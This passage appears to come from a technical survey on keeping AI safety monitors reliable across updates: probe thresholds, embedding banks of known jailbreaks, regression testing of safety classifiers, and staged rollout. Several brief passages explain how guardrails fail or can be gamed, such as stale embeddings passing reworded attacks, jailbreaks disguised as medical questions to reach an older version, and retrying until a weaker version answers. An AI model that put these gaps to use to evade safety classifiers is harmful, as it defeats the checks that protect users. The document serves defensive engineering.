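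AUROC fell by a median of 0.037 in Duan's LoRA cases but only 0.009 in Shire and Kim's own fine-tunes, and it isn't clear why. One possible reason is that Shire and Kim picked the best layer for each probe and trained it on 3,200 prompts, while Duan used six fixed layers and at most about 700 training prompts. At other layers, Shire and Kim's probes lost up to 0.11 of AUROC. But the studies also used different models, data and monitors, and their results don't show how much each difference contributed.

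Shire and Kim tested whether realignment would also correct the threshold. Duan doesn't specify how to fit the map, so they tried two methods. Ridge regression can stretch and mix activations freely, with a penalty on large coefficients. The Procrustes method can only rotate or reflect them. They counted how often the false-positive rate was still wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 after realignment:

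| | Ridge regression | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Fine-tunes of Mistral-7B | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

In the second phase, six of the nine false-positive rates were within a factor of 1.5 of the target before any repair, so realignment by ridge regression damaged thresholds that had been working. The map is fitted to bring activations close to the old ones on average, but it is not fitted to preserve the share of benign prompts that score above a given threshold.

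The test put ridge regression at a disadvantage, because Shire and Kim fitted these maps on 1,000 benign prompts and some of the models have 4,096 activations per layer. A map fitted on more prompts, including harmful ones, might do better. But a deployer who realigns a probe shouldn't assume that the old threshold still works.

Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts, by the method described earlier, worked much more reliably. In all nine first-phase cases, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The results for the Mistral-7B update with the largest rise show what this does and doesn't restore:

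| | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Old backbone | 1.01% | 39.6% |
| New backbone, old threshold | 15.12% | 79.1% |
| New backbone, new threshold | about 1% | 35.1% |

The new threshold removed the extra false positives, but recall was 4.5 points lower than before the update. On a second dataset, the same update and threshold reset lowered recall by 8.7 points, from 71.3% to 62.6%, though AUROC fell by only 0.004. In the other first-phase cases, recall stayed close to its old level or rose.

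Shire and Kim kept the weights and threshold but used the new backbone and recent traffic to recalculate the means and standard deviations that rescale the activations. This produced false-positive rates 5 to 24 times the target, and in eight of nine cases it was worse than doing nothing. The original means came from training prompts that were half harmful. Traffic is almost all benign, so its means are further towards the harmless side, and subtracting them raises every score. Recalculating with the original, balanced training prompts came much closer to the target, but a reset was still more accurate.

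A deployer who has kept both benign and labelled harmful prompts can use the two papers' methods together:

1. Score the benign prompts with the new backbone and count how many reach the old threshold.
2. Find the threshold that gives the intended false-positive rate, and measure recall at that threshold.
3. If recall is acceptable, adopt the new threshold.
4. If it isn't, realign or retrain the probe, then set the threshold again.

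Neither paper tested the fourth step in full. None of Shire and Kim's probes had a ranking that failed Duan's criteria, and Duan didn't check thresholds after realignment. The deployer also needs the stored prompts themselves, because old scores alone can't show how the new backbone processes them. The prompts need protection from tampering, since anyone who can alter them can influence the threshold.

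### Probes designed to survive an update

Another approach is to build the probe on something that changes less than the activations do. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose several hundred example prompts, called anchors. They describe each new prompt by the angles between its activations and those of every anchor:

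angle = arccos(u · v / (|u| |v|))

Here u and v are the activations for the prompt and the anchor. With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 angles, whatever the size of the backbone. If an update only rotated all the activations together, every angle and every score would stay the same. After a real update, the deployer runs the anchors through the new backbone to get their new activations, which requires no labels.

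Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's approach to test this on two Qwen2.5 models. Anchored probes that combined all the layers kept more of their AUROC after quantization and fine-tuning than ordinary probes did. Before any update, the design slightly lowered AUROC, which was 94.9% instead of 96.5% on one set of safety prompts and 87.5% instead of 88.6% on another.

The anchored probes could also be moved to a different model, which ordinary probes generally can't, but the results were uneven. On ToxicChat, one of the safety datasets, probes moved to three unfamiliar model families had AUROCs of 88%, 73% and 67%. A company switching to another developer's model would therefore need labelled prompts to check whether the probe still worked. Bakker and Louizos also report that recall at a fixed false-positive rate fell more than AUROC did. They didn't test whether a threshold set on the old model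 stays correct on the new one, so anchored probes need the same count of benign prompts after an update as other probes do.

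## Keeping stored embeddings usable with a new model

Some guardrails judge a prompt by comparing it with stored examples. They use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. If the embedding model changes, new prompts no longer match the stored examples until someone recomputes every stored embedding.

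### Guardrails that match prompts against a bank

Meta has documented one such guardrail in detail. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, describe a library of 7,050 example prompts, about half of them unsafe. Each entry holds the prompt, its label, its embedding and a short explanation. The guardrail handles a new prompt in three steps:

1. The embedding model computes the prompt's embedding.
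2. Search software finds the two safe and two unsafe examples with the closest embeddings.
3. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model reads the prompt with those four examples and gives the probability that it is unsafe.

Added examples take effect within minutes or hours, while retraining a classifier takes days or weeks. The verdicts depend heavily on which examples the search finds. When Chen and colleagues swapped the "safe" and "unsafe" labels in the library and removed the explanations, 99.5% of the verdicts on safe prompts changed, as did 12.3% of those on unsafe prompts.

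Other guardrails use similarity more directly. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) scores each prompt by its similarity to the three closest jailbreaks in a bank. It blocks close matches and checks the rest against written summaries of attack techniques.

Deployers can also buy this kind of matching as a service. Microsoft's *Custom categories* describes one in which a deployer uploads a few examples of a new kind of harmful content and embedding search finds similar items. The commands in Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)* specify the API version but not the embedding model's version, so a deployer can't use them to pin the model.

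### Why old and new embeddings don't match

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and a guardrail flags any prompt whose cosine similarity to a stored attack is at least 0.9. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For embeddings (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) of length 1, it equals x₁x₂ + y₁y₂.

Now suppose a new model turns every embedding by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x):

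| | Old embedding | New embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attack | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Reworded attack | (0.98, 0.17) | (−0.17, 0.98) |
| Harmless question | (0.17, −0.98) | (0.98, 0.17) |

Within either column, the reworded attack has a similarity of 0.98 to the stored attack, and the harmless question has a similarity of 0.17. The rotation preserves every distance, so the new model is exactly as good as the old one. But if the bank still holds the old embedding, (1, 0), the reworded attack scores −0.17 and the harmless question scores 0.98, so the guardrail passes the attack and blocks the question. No new threshold can fix this, because the harmless question scores higher than the attack.

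Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and unrelated directions in a space that large are usually nearly perpendicular. A mismatch between the stored embeddings and the new model would therefore tend to lower most similarities, and a guardrail that blocks only close matches could end up blocking almost nothing. Users would see fewer refusals and no error message.

The software is likely to report an error only if the old and new embeddings differ in length. Google's *Embeddings* guide lists two models that both produce 3,072 numbers by default, so a database could accept embeddings from both. The guide also tells developers to put the same task instruction before stored and new texts when comparing texts of the same kind. Changing the instruction can therefore cause a mismatch even if the model stays the same.

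A deployer can check for all of this by embedding a few stored examples again and comparing the results with the stored embeddings. If nothing has changed, each similarity should be almost exactly 1. In the example above, the similarity between the attack's new and stored embeddings would be 0.

### Training the new model to match old items

Companies that run image search met this problem before guardrail developers did, because they store embeddings of millions or billions of pictures. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, proposed training the new model so that its embeddings can be compared directly with the old ones. Their test for compatibility is:

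accuracy(new queries, old stored items) > accuracy(old queries, old stored items)

A stricter version applies to every pair of images. The new model must place each query at least as close to stored images of the same person as the old model did, and at least as far from images of anyone else. Checking every pair is impractical for a large collection, so the paper uses the average.

Their method, backward-compatible training, relies on the fact that a face-recognition model has two parts during training. One computes the embedding, and the other is a classifier that uses the embedding to name the person. The new model's loss includes both the new classifier and the old one:

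loss = new classifier's error + λ × old classifier's error

Both classifiers take the new embeddings as input, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Because the old classifier is frozen, its error can be reduced only by placing each person's new embedding near that person's old embeddings. For people who weren't in the old training data, the researchers average the old model's embeddings of their pictures and use the result as the missing classifier weights. Training the new model to agree with the old one on output labels, as focal distillation does, wouldn't guarantee that the embeddings match.

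They trained the old model on half the people in 1.7 million celebrity pictures and the new one on all of them. The table gives results on a separate set of faces. Verification is the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts when it wrongly accepts one in 10,000 pairs of different people. Search is the share of known people it identifies when 1% of searches for strangers return a match.

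| Model for queries | Model for stored items | Verification | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 77.9% | 59.3% |
| New, trained normally | Old | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New, penalised for distance from old embeddings | Old | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| New, backward-compatible | Old | 80.6% | 70.7% |
| New, backward-compatible | Same new model | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| New, trained normally | Same new model | 87.0% | 76.9% |

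Without compatible training, the old embeddings were useless to the new model. With it, the company could upgrade without recomputing the old embeddings and still get 65% of the possible improvement in search, though only 30% in verification.

The last two rows show how much compatibility reduced performance. Even after every stored item was recomputed, the compatible model was 1.4 points worse in verification and 2.5 points worse in search than one trained normally. Leaving the old items in place made it worse by another 5.0 and 3.7 points.

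These averages can hide negative flips, which could affect up to 29.3% of searches. Both measures also use a new threshold for each pair of models, so they don't show whether a deployer's old similarity threshold would still work.

The method has limits. When Shen and colleagues changed the type of training loss between versions, verification against old items fell from 73.3% to 67.1%, so the update failed their test. They also trained a chain of three models on growing amounts of data, each compatible with the one before. When searching items stored by the first model, the three models scored 22.6%, 39.0% and 36.1%, respectively. The third was still compatible with the first, but it did worse than the second and far worse than the 76.9% that full recomputation would have allowed.

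Later methods try to reduce the loss of accuracy. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) lists several, such as aligning class centres or making the new embeddings longer. But all of them require control over the new model's training, which most guardrail developers don't have. For example, *Spider-Sense* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents that stores attack patterns as embeddings from BGE-M3, a public model. Its developers would have to use the next version of BGE as released.

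### Mapping between old and new embeddings

A developer who can't retrain the model can instead learn a map between the two sets of embeddings, similar to the one realignment uses for a probe's activations. In the two-dimensional example, the map (x, y) → (y, −x) rotates the new embeddings back and restores every match.

Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, tested maps that convert each new query into the old model's terms. The developer fits the map g to stored items embedded with both models, minimising the average of:

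|g(new embedding) − old embedding|²

The map can be a rotation, a simple linear formula or a small neural network. With 20,000 pairs from a collection of a million texts, the maps recovered 95% to 99% of the new model's recall (the share of the right items that appear in the top ten results) and added less than 10 microseconds per query.

The comparison that makes a map look so attractive leaves out the old model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, point out that a map is worth using only if it beats leaving the old system alone. In one of their upgrades, the old model's recall was 0.834 and the new one's was 0.881, so a map would have to recover 94.7% of the new model's recall to match the old one. A rotation recovered 47%, and the best of five kinds of map recovered 64%.

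They tested 15 pairs of models on text and code, and maps beat the old model for only one pair, a small and a large model from the Qwen3-Embedding family. The best map for that pair gained 0.004, about a tenth of what full recomputation would have gained.

The two papers used different models, data and definitions of a right answer. Vejendla counted the items that the new model itself would have returned, so the new model scored 100% by definition and the test couldn't show whether it was better than the old one. Zhao and colleagues used documents that assessors had judged relevant. One of Vejendla's baselines is also hard to explain. New queries with no map supposedly recovered 59% to 72% of recall on text, although the two models produce embeddings of different lengths (384 and 768 numbers). The 2026 results are therefore a better guide to what a map can do.

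Neither paper tested a guardrail. If the old embedding model is still available, a guardrail developer can run it to get exact embeddings, so there is little reason to approximate them by mapping new ones into the old space. A map is more useful when other systems depend on the old format. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a service in which retraining those systems made each change of embeddings take months or even quarters. Its developers used a linear map to convert the new embeddings to the old format. Tests with users found no loss, though the systems didn't improve either.

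Maps can also run in the other direction, converting stored embeddings for use with the new model. This is called forward compatibility. An old embedding may lack details that the new model would use, and no map can recover them from the embedding alone, because two prompts with the same old embedding will get the same converted one. Forward-compatible training therefore stores side information about each item, computed by a separate model, and uses it in the conversion. The developer has to plan for this when first storing the item. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* notes that such information is often unavailable, and that converting every item in a very large database can take a lot of computation. It also cites a recent method for text, Embedding Converter, which uses the relative distances between embeddings and achieves strong compatibility.

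### When to recompute

For most guardrails, recomputing the bank is better because the bank is small. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) lists OpenAI's prices for two embedding models as $0.02 and $0.13 per million tokens. At 100 tokens per example, recomputing a library the size of Class-RAG's would cost between one and ten cents. A billion examples of that length would cost $2,000 to $13,000, and according to the paper, collections of that size take days to process even on high-end hardware.

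The developer can keep the old model and bank running while re-embedding the collection, then switch both at once. If the collection is large, the developer can start using the new model sooner by having the old index pick, say, 50 candidates for each query. The new model embeds any candidates it hasn't already embedded, then ranks all of them. In the upgrade described above, Zhao and colleagues found that this brought recall within 0.002 of the new model's after re-embedding 26% of a million texts. This method postpones the rest of the re-embedding but doesn't avoid it, because the old index can't be retired until every text has been re-embedded.

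They also prove a limit on how much of the collection a given number of queries will use:

expected share re-embedded ≤ 1 − (1 − K/N)^m

Here K is the number of candidates per query, N is the size of the collection, and m is the number of queries. With 50 candidates, a library of 7,050 examples and 1,000 prompts, the limit is 99.9%. A guardrail could therefore re-embed nearly its whole library within minutes of going live, making users wait while it does so. Re-embedding the library before launch would be simpler.

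Recomputing embeddings requires the original texts, so a developer should store them along with the labels, the name and version of the embedding model, and any task instruction. If the developer had to delete some texts under a privacy rule, the old embeddings of those texts can stay in a separate bank. The guardrail would then embed each prompt with both the old and new models and check each result against the matching bank. Mapping the old embeddings into the new model's embedding space would avoid running two models, but the guardrail could miss some matches.

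The new model may be no better than the old one. Zhao and colleagues found that two of the 14 model changes in their main comparison moved recall by less than 0.001. They advise measuring the difference on the collection that will be in use, because results from a smaller sample can be wrong in either direction.

Even recomputing every stored embedding won't reproduce the old decisions. The new model may place a prompt closer to different examples, and its similarity scores may be higher or lower overall, so any similarity threshold needs resetting. When Chen and colleagues tried a second embedding model in Class-RAG, the area under the precision-recall curve stayed at 1.000 on ordinary prompts but fell from 0.877 to 0.789 on prompts with simulated typing errors.

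## Comparing the old and new versions prompt by prompt

None of the methods so far guarantees that an update breaks nothing. A provider or deployer can find out what it broke by running both versions on the same prompts and examining those where their decisions differ.

### Running the comparison

The comparison uses two collections of prompts. The regression set consists of labelled prompts that matter to the product, such as past incidents, decisions that users successfully appealed, entries from the blocklist and allowlist, and examples from every category and language the product depends on. The traffic sample is a random, unlabelled selection of recent prompts, and shows how often decisions change in normal use. The procedure has six steps:

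1. Run the old version on both collections twice and count the decisions that differ between the two runs.
2. Run the new version. Each version should use the threshold intended for the product.
3. List the prompts on which the old and new decisions differ.
4. Label the listed prompts from the traffic sample, and recheck the labels of those from the regression set.
5. Sort the listed prompts into new misses, new false positives, corrected misses and corrected false positives.
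6. Count each kind separately for each category of harm, topic, language and customer.

A regression set of obvious cases will miss many new false positives. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a prompt classifier whose training data pairs each narrow kind of harm with the legitimate uses closest to it. For example, it pairs arson with fire investigation, because both use words like "accelerant" and "ignition point". The data also includes harmless prompts on everyday subjects. A regression set with both kinds of harmless prompt can show whether an update has made a classifier too sensitive to certain words or too strict in general.

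The old version has to be run twice because language models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 benchmark questions, with the same hardware and software and no deliberate randomness. On 1.3% of the questions, one run was right and the other wrong. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. The cause is rounding error, which depends on the order of the computer's calculations.

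A guard model that writes a single word probably varies less than this, because small errors have less text to build up in. Suppose the old version changes 1% of its own decisions when rerun. If the update changes 8.5%, rounding explains little of the difference, but if it changes only 1.5%, most of the flips may have nothing to do with the update. For the same reason, both versions should run on the same hardware and software.

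Reviewers only need to label the prompts on which the two versions disagree. Where two versions of a safe/unsafe classifier agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the prompt can't be a flip. In the 10,000-prompt example, that leaves 850 prompts to label. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, used this shortcut in a system that automatically tests each new version of a model. By a standard formula, estimating one model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability takes more than 46,000 labels. If an update changes no more than 10% of predictions, their system can estimate the change in accuracy that precisely with about 2,200 new labels. They estimate that this labelling would take three hours at five seconds per label. Applying a long safety policy would take longer.

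Their system also lets users cap the share of predictions that an update may change. Checking this cap requires no labels. The example changed 8.5% of decisions, so it would pass a cap of 10%. One of the most popular rules among their users combined such a cap with a minimum gain in accuracy.

The shortcut hides mistakes that both versions make. A team can count new misses in its traffic but can't calculate recall, because it doesn't know how many harmful prompts both versions let through. Traffic also contains so few harmful prompts that a sample may show no new misses even if recall has dropped. The team therefore has to measure recall on the labelled harmful prompts in the regression set.

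### Reading the counts

In the example, the new version broke 400 decisions and fixed 450. If the update had made no difference to overall accuracy, each changed decision would be equally likely to be a break or a fix, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

z = (fixed − broken) / √(fixed + broken) = (450 − 400) / √850 = 1.7

A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time, so the half-point gain in accuracy could be chance. The 9,150 prompts on which the versions agree don't affect z. If the new version had fixed 50 prompts and broken none, the gain in accuracy would be the same, but z would be 7.1, which chance would almost never produce.

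Calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is better when the two versions disagree on few prompts or the result is close to the cut-off for significance. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two language models whose accuracy differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximate test gave a probability of 4.9% and the exact test gave 5.4%, which fall on opposite sides of the usual 5% cut-off.

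McNemar's test shows whether an update helped on balance, but not how many correct results it turned into errors. Kübler and colleagues compared two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the original. One changed 8.7% of results without any loss of accuracy. The other changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, a highly significant drop on McNemar's test (p = 0.00002). They conclude that the share of changed results is a poor guide to whether a model has got worse, which is right for someone choosing a compressed model. But a deployer's cut-offs, rules and allowlists depend on individual decisions, and can fail even if new errors and fixes cancel out. A safety classifier's provider therefore needs both the test and the negative flip rate.

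The negative flip rate in the example is 4.0%. To judge whether that is high, Yan and colleagues divide it by the rate expected if the two versions made their errors independently:

relative negative flip rate = negative flip rate / (old accuracy × new error rate) = 0.04 / (0.92 × 0.075) = 0.58

A value of 0 means that nothing broke, and a value of 1 means that the new version is as likely to be wrong on prompts the old one got right as on any others. In Yan and colleagues' image tests, the relative rate was 0.30 after simple retraining, 0.42 after an update that doubled the number of classes, and 0.11 with focal distillation. Compared with these rates, 0.58 is high. The measure also reveals instability in very accurate classifiers. If both versions are 99% accurate, a negative flip rate of only 0.5% gives a relative rate of 0.51.

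The 1,000 medical questions look very different from the rest:

| | Broken | Fixed | z | Negative flip rate | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 400 | 450 | 1.7 | 4.0% | 0.58 |
| Medical questions | 240 | 10 | −14.5 | 24.0% | 0.93 |
| All other prompts | 160 | 440 | 11.4 | 1.8% | 0.36 |

The overall z of 1.7 combines two opposite changes, both far too large to be due to chance. The new version is wrong on 25% of the medical questions that the old one got right and on 27% of all medical questions, a relative rate of 0.93. The old version's success on a medical question therefore hardly helps predict whether the new one will get it right.

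### How many prompts each group needs

The damage to the medical questions was so great that 100 of them would have revealed it. Smaller changes need more prompts. The standard formula that Kotawala uses can be written in terms of changed decisions:

N = 7.85 × (s − d²) / d²

Here s is the share of decisions that change and d is the change in the error rate. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For the whole example, s is 0.085 and d is 0.005, so N is about 26,700. The example's 10,000 prompts were too few for a good chance of confirming a half-point gain.

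The next table applies the formula to a group of benign prompts whose false-positive rate doubles. It assumes one corrected false positive for every five new ones.

| False-positive rate | Benign prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 4% → 8% | 290 |
| 1% → 2% | 1,170 |
| 0.1% → 0.2% | 11,800 |

Each of these samples should produce about 17 changed decisions. A team that finds only three in 1,000 prompts from a customer has too little evidence to say whether that customer is better or worse off.

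Many online calculators assume that each version gets its own set of prompts, so they can give the wrong answer here. A common correction is to multiply the result by one minus the correlation between the two versions' scores. When Kotawala tried this with five tools and formulas on a comparison that needed 1,028 prompts, three of them gave 515.

Many small groups will show no negative flips, but this doesn't prove that none occur. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a team that finds no flips can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. That limit is about 7% for 40 Swahili prompts, 1% for 300 Spanish prompts, and 0.1% for 3,000 prompts.

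These figures assume independent prompts, so a group with many related prompts needs more of them. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard and found that the test had too few questions to reliably separate the models in four of the pairs. That rose to six pairs once he allowed for questions on the same subject being related.

### People who have learned the old version's mistakes

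Moderators who review a classifier's flags learn where to trust it. They may find, for example, that it is reliable on slurs but poor on sarcasm, and check its decisions accordingly. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens to this knowledge after an update. In an online experiment, participants judged whether objects from a simulated production line were defective, with advice from an AI system whose mistakes followed a pattern they could learn. Updating to a more accurate version improved the human-AI team's performance, unless the new version made mistakes in cases where the old one had been reliable. People then kept trusting it in those cases, and the team performed worse than before the update.

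The task was artificial, and its patterns were easier to learn than those of a real moderation classifier. Moderators may therefore know less about the old version than the participants did, and lose less when it is replaced. But they may also take longer to notice a change, because they rarely find out straight away that a decision was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update by its compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct decisions that the new version also gets right. The score is 8,800 out of 9,200 (95.7%) in the example and 720 out of 960 (75%) for the medical questions. Subtracting the score from 1 and dividing by the new version's error rate gives the relative negative flip rate. Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining didn't produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks.

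They proposed adding a penalty for new errors during training. Yan and colleagues later tried such a penalty, which gives extra weight to examples the old model got right. It reduced the negative flip rate only slightly on ImageNet, from 6.4% to 5.7%, and raised it from 7.8% to 11.1% on a collection of nature photographs. Focal distillation did much better on both datasets.

The compatibility score counts every prompt equally, but a new mistake does more damage where reviewers have stopped checking the classifier's decisions. A deployer can find the groups of prompts where reviewers almost always accepted the old version's decision, and count the negative flips in those groups first. If there are many, reviewers need to know about them before the new version goes live.

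### Predicting which decisions will regress

Labelling takes time, so deployers would like a signal that identifies likely regressions as prompts arrive. Sheng and Lu tested seven signals on updates to open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The tests covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Some signals, such as a model's confidence in its answer, use only one version. Others compare the two, such as likelihood drift, which measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one.

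They first measured how well the new model's confidence separated regressions from answers that stayed correct, using AUROC, then checked how much each other signal added. The table gives the range over five updates:

| Test | AUROC of the new model's confidence | Change from adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.82 to 0.85 | not tested |
| GSM8K (simpler maths) | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.07 to +0.04 |
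| MATH (harder maths) | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.01 to +0.08 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.11 to +0.22 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.02 to +0.10 |

No signal was best for every task or every update. Confidence worked well on multiple-choice questions, and likelihood drift helped most often on harder maths and programming. Some of the variation is probably noise, especially on HumanEval, where each update caused only 10 to 17 regressions. Combining several signals that compare the versions rarely beat the best one alone. Yan and colleagues had similar trouble with image classifiers. Images that regressed tended to have high uncertainty, but not high enough to distinguish them clearly from other images.

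These results are also too optimistic for live use, because they cover only questions the old model answered correctly, and a deployer doesn't know which those are. When Sheng and Lu included every question, the AUROC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence is also common on questions the old model got wrong, where going back to it wouldn't help. A measure of how much the two models' answers differed fell from at least 0.94 to between 0.67 and 0.77, because it detects that an answer has changed but not which answer is right. A deployer with two versions of a safety classifier has the same problem. Comparing their decisions finds all 850 disagreements in the example but doesn't identify the 400 that are regressions.

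Sheng and Lu still tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. The table shows the results for a signal that compares the two versions. The numbers of answers lost can be calculated from their other figures.

| Update and test | Regressions repaired | Correct new answers lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 12 of 45 | about 16 | −0.3 points |
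| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, MBPP | 8 of 26 | 8 | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, HumanEval | 5 of 17 | 2 | +1.8 points |

Only the last case produced a gain, and that gain was three programming problems. The signals were chosen after the results were seen, so a deployer choosing in advance should expect a smaller gain.

Sending cases back to the old version changes the outcome only where the two versions disagree, and it reduces total errors only if the old version is right in more than half of those disagreements. In the example, the old version is right in 400 of 850 disagreements, or 47%, so sending them all back would restore the old version's lower accuracy. For medical questions, it is right in 240 of 250, or 96%. If the operator sent only medical questions to the old version, total errors would fall from 750 to 520. It is therefore more dependable to send back groups that the labelled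 comparison has shown to be worse off under the new version than to rely on a general signal of doubt.

Attackers could exploit this kind of routing by disguising a jailbreak as a medical question to reach the old version, which still has weaknesses that the update fixed. Routing by customer account is safer than routing by topic, because an attacker can't change accounts just by rewording a prompt. The old version's recall on recent attacks still needs checking before it handles any traffic.

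### When the comparison misleads

Wrong labels do more harm here than in an ordinary accuracy test. When two versions of a safe/unsafe classifier disagree, exactly one is right, so a wrong label turns a break into a fix or a fix into a break. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, the measured gap between breaks and fixes shrinks to 1 − 2e times its true size. With 20% of labels wrong, the 240 breaks and 10 fixes among medical questions would appear as about 194 and 56. That regression would still be obvious, but a small one could be missed.

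Error rates this high are plausible because the prompts that versions classify differently are often ambiguous. Annotators for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) rated difficult prompts from a public safety dataset on a four-point scale of harm because many were ambiguous. *Protect* (2025) used a language model to check the labels in its own training data. The model's labels differed from the existing ones in about 21% of cases, mostly because it classified flagged content as harmless. The model could have been wrong in some of those cases.

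Reviewers should label disagreements without knowing which version made which decision. Two people can label each prompt and a third can settle differences, with prompts that remain disputed counted separately. Labels from past moderation need particular care because reviewers who could see the old version's decisions may have been inclined to accept them. This would make some of the new version's corrections look like regressions.

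A deliberate policy change can also look like an error unless reviewers label each disagreement under both the old and new rules. If 150 of the 400 apparent regressions are requests that only the new policy allows, the provider should report 250 regressions and 150 intended changes. Deployers may have to relabel the prompts under their own rules, because a request the provider now allows could still be unacceptable in a children's app.

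Labelling only the prompts on which the two versions disagree can miss errors after a policy change. If the new version still blocks something that the new policy allows, both versions make the same decision, so the prompt isn't labelled. The provider therefore needs a separate set of labelled prompts for the rules that changed.

Testing many groups produces false alarms. If a provider tests 50 groups at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect two or three apparent changes, and the chance of at least one is 92% if the groups are independent. The provider can use a stricter level, such as 0.1%, but each group then needs about 2.2 times as many prompts.

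Kübler and colleagues offer an alternative called the max drop test, which checks whether the largest decline in any group is bigger than chance would produce among that many groups. The tester calculates z for each group and notes the largest decline. A computer then replaces every changed decision with a coin toss, thousands of times, and counts how often the largest simulated decline is at least as big as the observed one. For one compressed model, a test on all the results together detected no significant loss (p = 0.21), but the max drop test detected one (p = 0.014). A deployer who decided in advance to check only its own traffic doesn't need this correction. Someone who notices a suspicious group while reading the disagreements should confirm it on new prompts.

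Finally, a regression set becomes less reliable with reuse, because developers learn something about the test from each result they see and can adjust the next version to pass it. For one standard accuracy check on 32 successive versions, Renggli and colleagues calculate that a test set needs about 63,000 labelled items if developers never see the results, and 157,000 if they learn after each version whether it passed. Their system counts how often a test set has been used and signals when it needs replacing. Developers can then have the old set.

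Their system doesn't detect changes in the traffic itself, so the classifier could keep doing well on a set of last year's attacks while missing this month's. A team should draw a new traffic sample for every release and add recent incidents to the regression set.

Dropping prompts whose results never seem to change makes room in a test set, but it can also hide regressions. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping them when testing compressed models. On one benchmark, they removed the 5,604 of 12,032 questions that gave the same result in ten deliberately varied runs of the original model. This nearly halved the work but missed 11% of the flips caused by one kind of compression and 14% of those caused by another. For a safety classifier, some of the missed flips would be on prompts that the old version got right every time, where deployers are most likely to rely on its decisions without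 checking.

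## Releasing the new version: pinning, notice, trial running and rollback

A new version can pass every test on saved prompts and still cause trouble if all customers get it at once. Cisco describes customers who start using a more aggressive model without knowing it, "breaking workflows that seemed fine only a few hours ago". A more careful provider first runs the new version silently, then applies its decisions to a small share of users, and stops if the number of flags goes outside set limits. The provider keeps the old version available so that it can roll back and deployers have time to adapt.

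### Trial running, staged exposure and rollback

In a silent trial, or shadow mode, the old version makes the decisions while the new one scores the same live prompts and only logs its results. This requires running two classifiers on every prompt, but the new version's mistakes don't affect users. The log also provides a sample of real traffic for comparing the two versions prompt by prompt.

Shadow mode can mislead in two ways. First, the log counts flags on later messages in a conversation even if the new version would have blocked the first one, when the user might have rephrased it or left. Second, attackers are still trying to beat the old version during the trial, so the new one will probably catch more of their prompts than it will once they start probing it directly.

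In staged exposure, also called a canary release, the new version makes real decisions for a small group, such as 1% of accounts. Assigning whole accounts keeps decisions consistent for each user. It also stops an attacker from resubmitting a jailbreak from the same account until it reaches the version that misses it. If software instead chose between the two versions at random for each prompt, with equal odds, a jailbreak that only one version misses would get through in two tries on average.

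The team should set its stopping criteria in advance. Suppose a product handles 200,000 prompts a day and the old version flags 1% of them. If the new version receives 1% of the traffic, or 2,000 prompts a day, it should flag about 20 of them if the flag rate hasn't changed. If the team stops the release on any day with 35 or more flags, chance will cause a stop on only 0.15% of days. If the flag rate has doubled, this rule will catch it on the first day 81% of the time, and within two days 96% of the time. A fall is harder to detect. If the rate has halved, a rule to stop at eight or fewer flags would catch it on the first day only a third of the time.

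At a stricter setting that flags 0.1% of prompts, the same 1% share would take ten days to produce 20 flags. A silent trial on all the traffic would produce 200 in one day, so it is better for checking the flag rate. Staged exposure can then show user reactions that the trial can't, such as appeals, complaints and users giving up after a refusal. The team still has to measure recall on its labelled set.

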